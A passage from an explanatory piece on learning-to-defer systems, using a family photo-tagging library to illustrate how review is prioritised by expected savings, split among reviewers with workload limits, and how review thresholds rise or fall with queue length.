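Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when the day ends. A portrait might score 0.90 and take half a minute to check, while a wedding group scores 0.70 and takes three minutes. If each missed error wastes ten minutes, checking the portrait saves an average of two minutes per minute of review, and checking the wedding group saves one. The portrait therefore comes first, even though the software is more confident about it. Facebook did something similar in 2020 when it gave its remaining reviewers the most harmful content first, because $C_e$ is highest for that content.

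When reviewers differ in skill, it also matters who gets which case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) assigns a whole batch of cases at once, with a limit on each person's workload. Suppose the library has ten bright pictures and ten dim ones, and the girls' mother and uncle can each check ten. The mother is right about 99% of the bright pictures and 98% of the dim ones, the uncle about 97% and 50%. If the bright pictures arrive first and each goes to the more accurate person, the mother checks all of them, the uncle gets the dim ones, and about 15 of the 20 answers are right. If the software waits for the whole batch and gives the uncle the bright pictures and the mother the dim ones, 19 or 20 are right. The paper tested its method on fraud detection with simulated experts, so the gain with real ones may differ.

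Cases also arrive unevenly. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticises the fixed thresholds that content moderation typically uses to decide which posts people review, because they ignore how long the queue already is. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of asking an expert likewise depends on the state of the queue. A simplified version of the idea adds a charge of $w$ for each of the $D$ days that a new case would have to wait, so the software asks a person when

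$$s < 1 - \frac{C_r + wD}{C_e}$$

With a check that costs half a minute, an error that costs ten minutes and a charge of 0.1 minutes per day, the threshold depends on the queue as follows:

| Waiting time | Review threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| 10 days | 0.85 |
| 30 days | 0.65 |

After a holiday with 3,000 new pictures, the library would show the family only the most doubtful ones for review, then show them more as they caught up. In both papers, however, the system learns the right answer for a case only after a person has reviewed it. While the threshold is at 0.65, a picture of Bea that scores 0.80 for Ana is not sent for review, so the software learns nothing from it.

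The company could set aside some reviewers' time for labelling other cases. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* argues against a separate allocation, because it can't adapt when the number of posts changes and may waste reviewers' time. But a small allocation wouldn't take much time, since an audit sample of 300 accepted predictions would use about 3% of the day's reviewing time even with the halved staff of 14.
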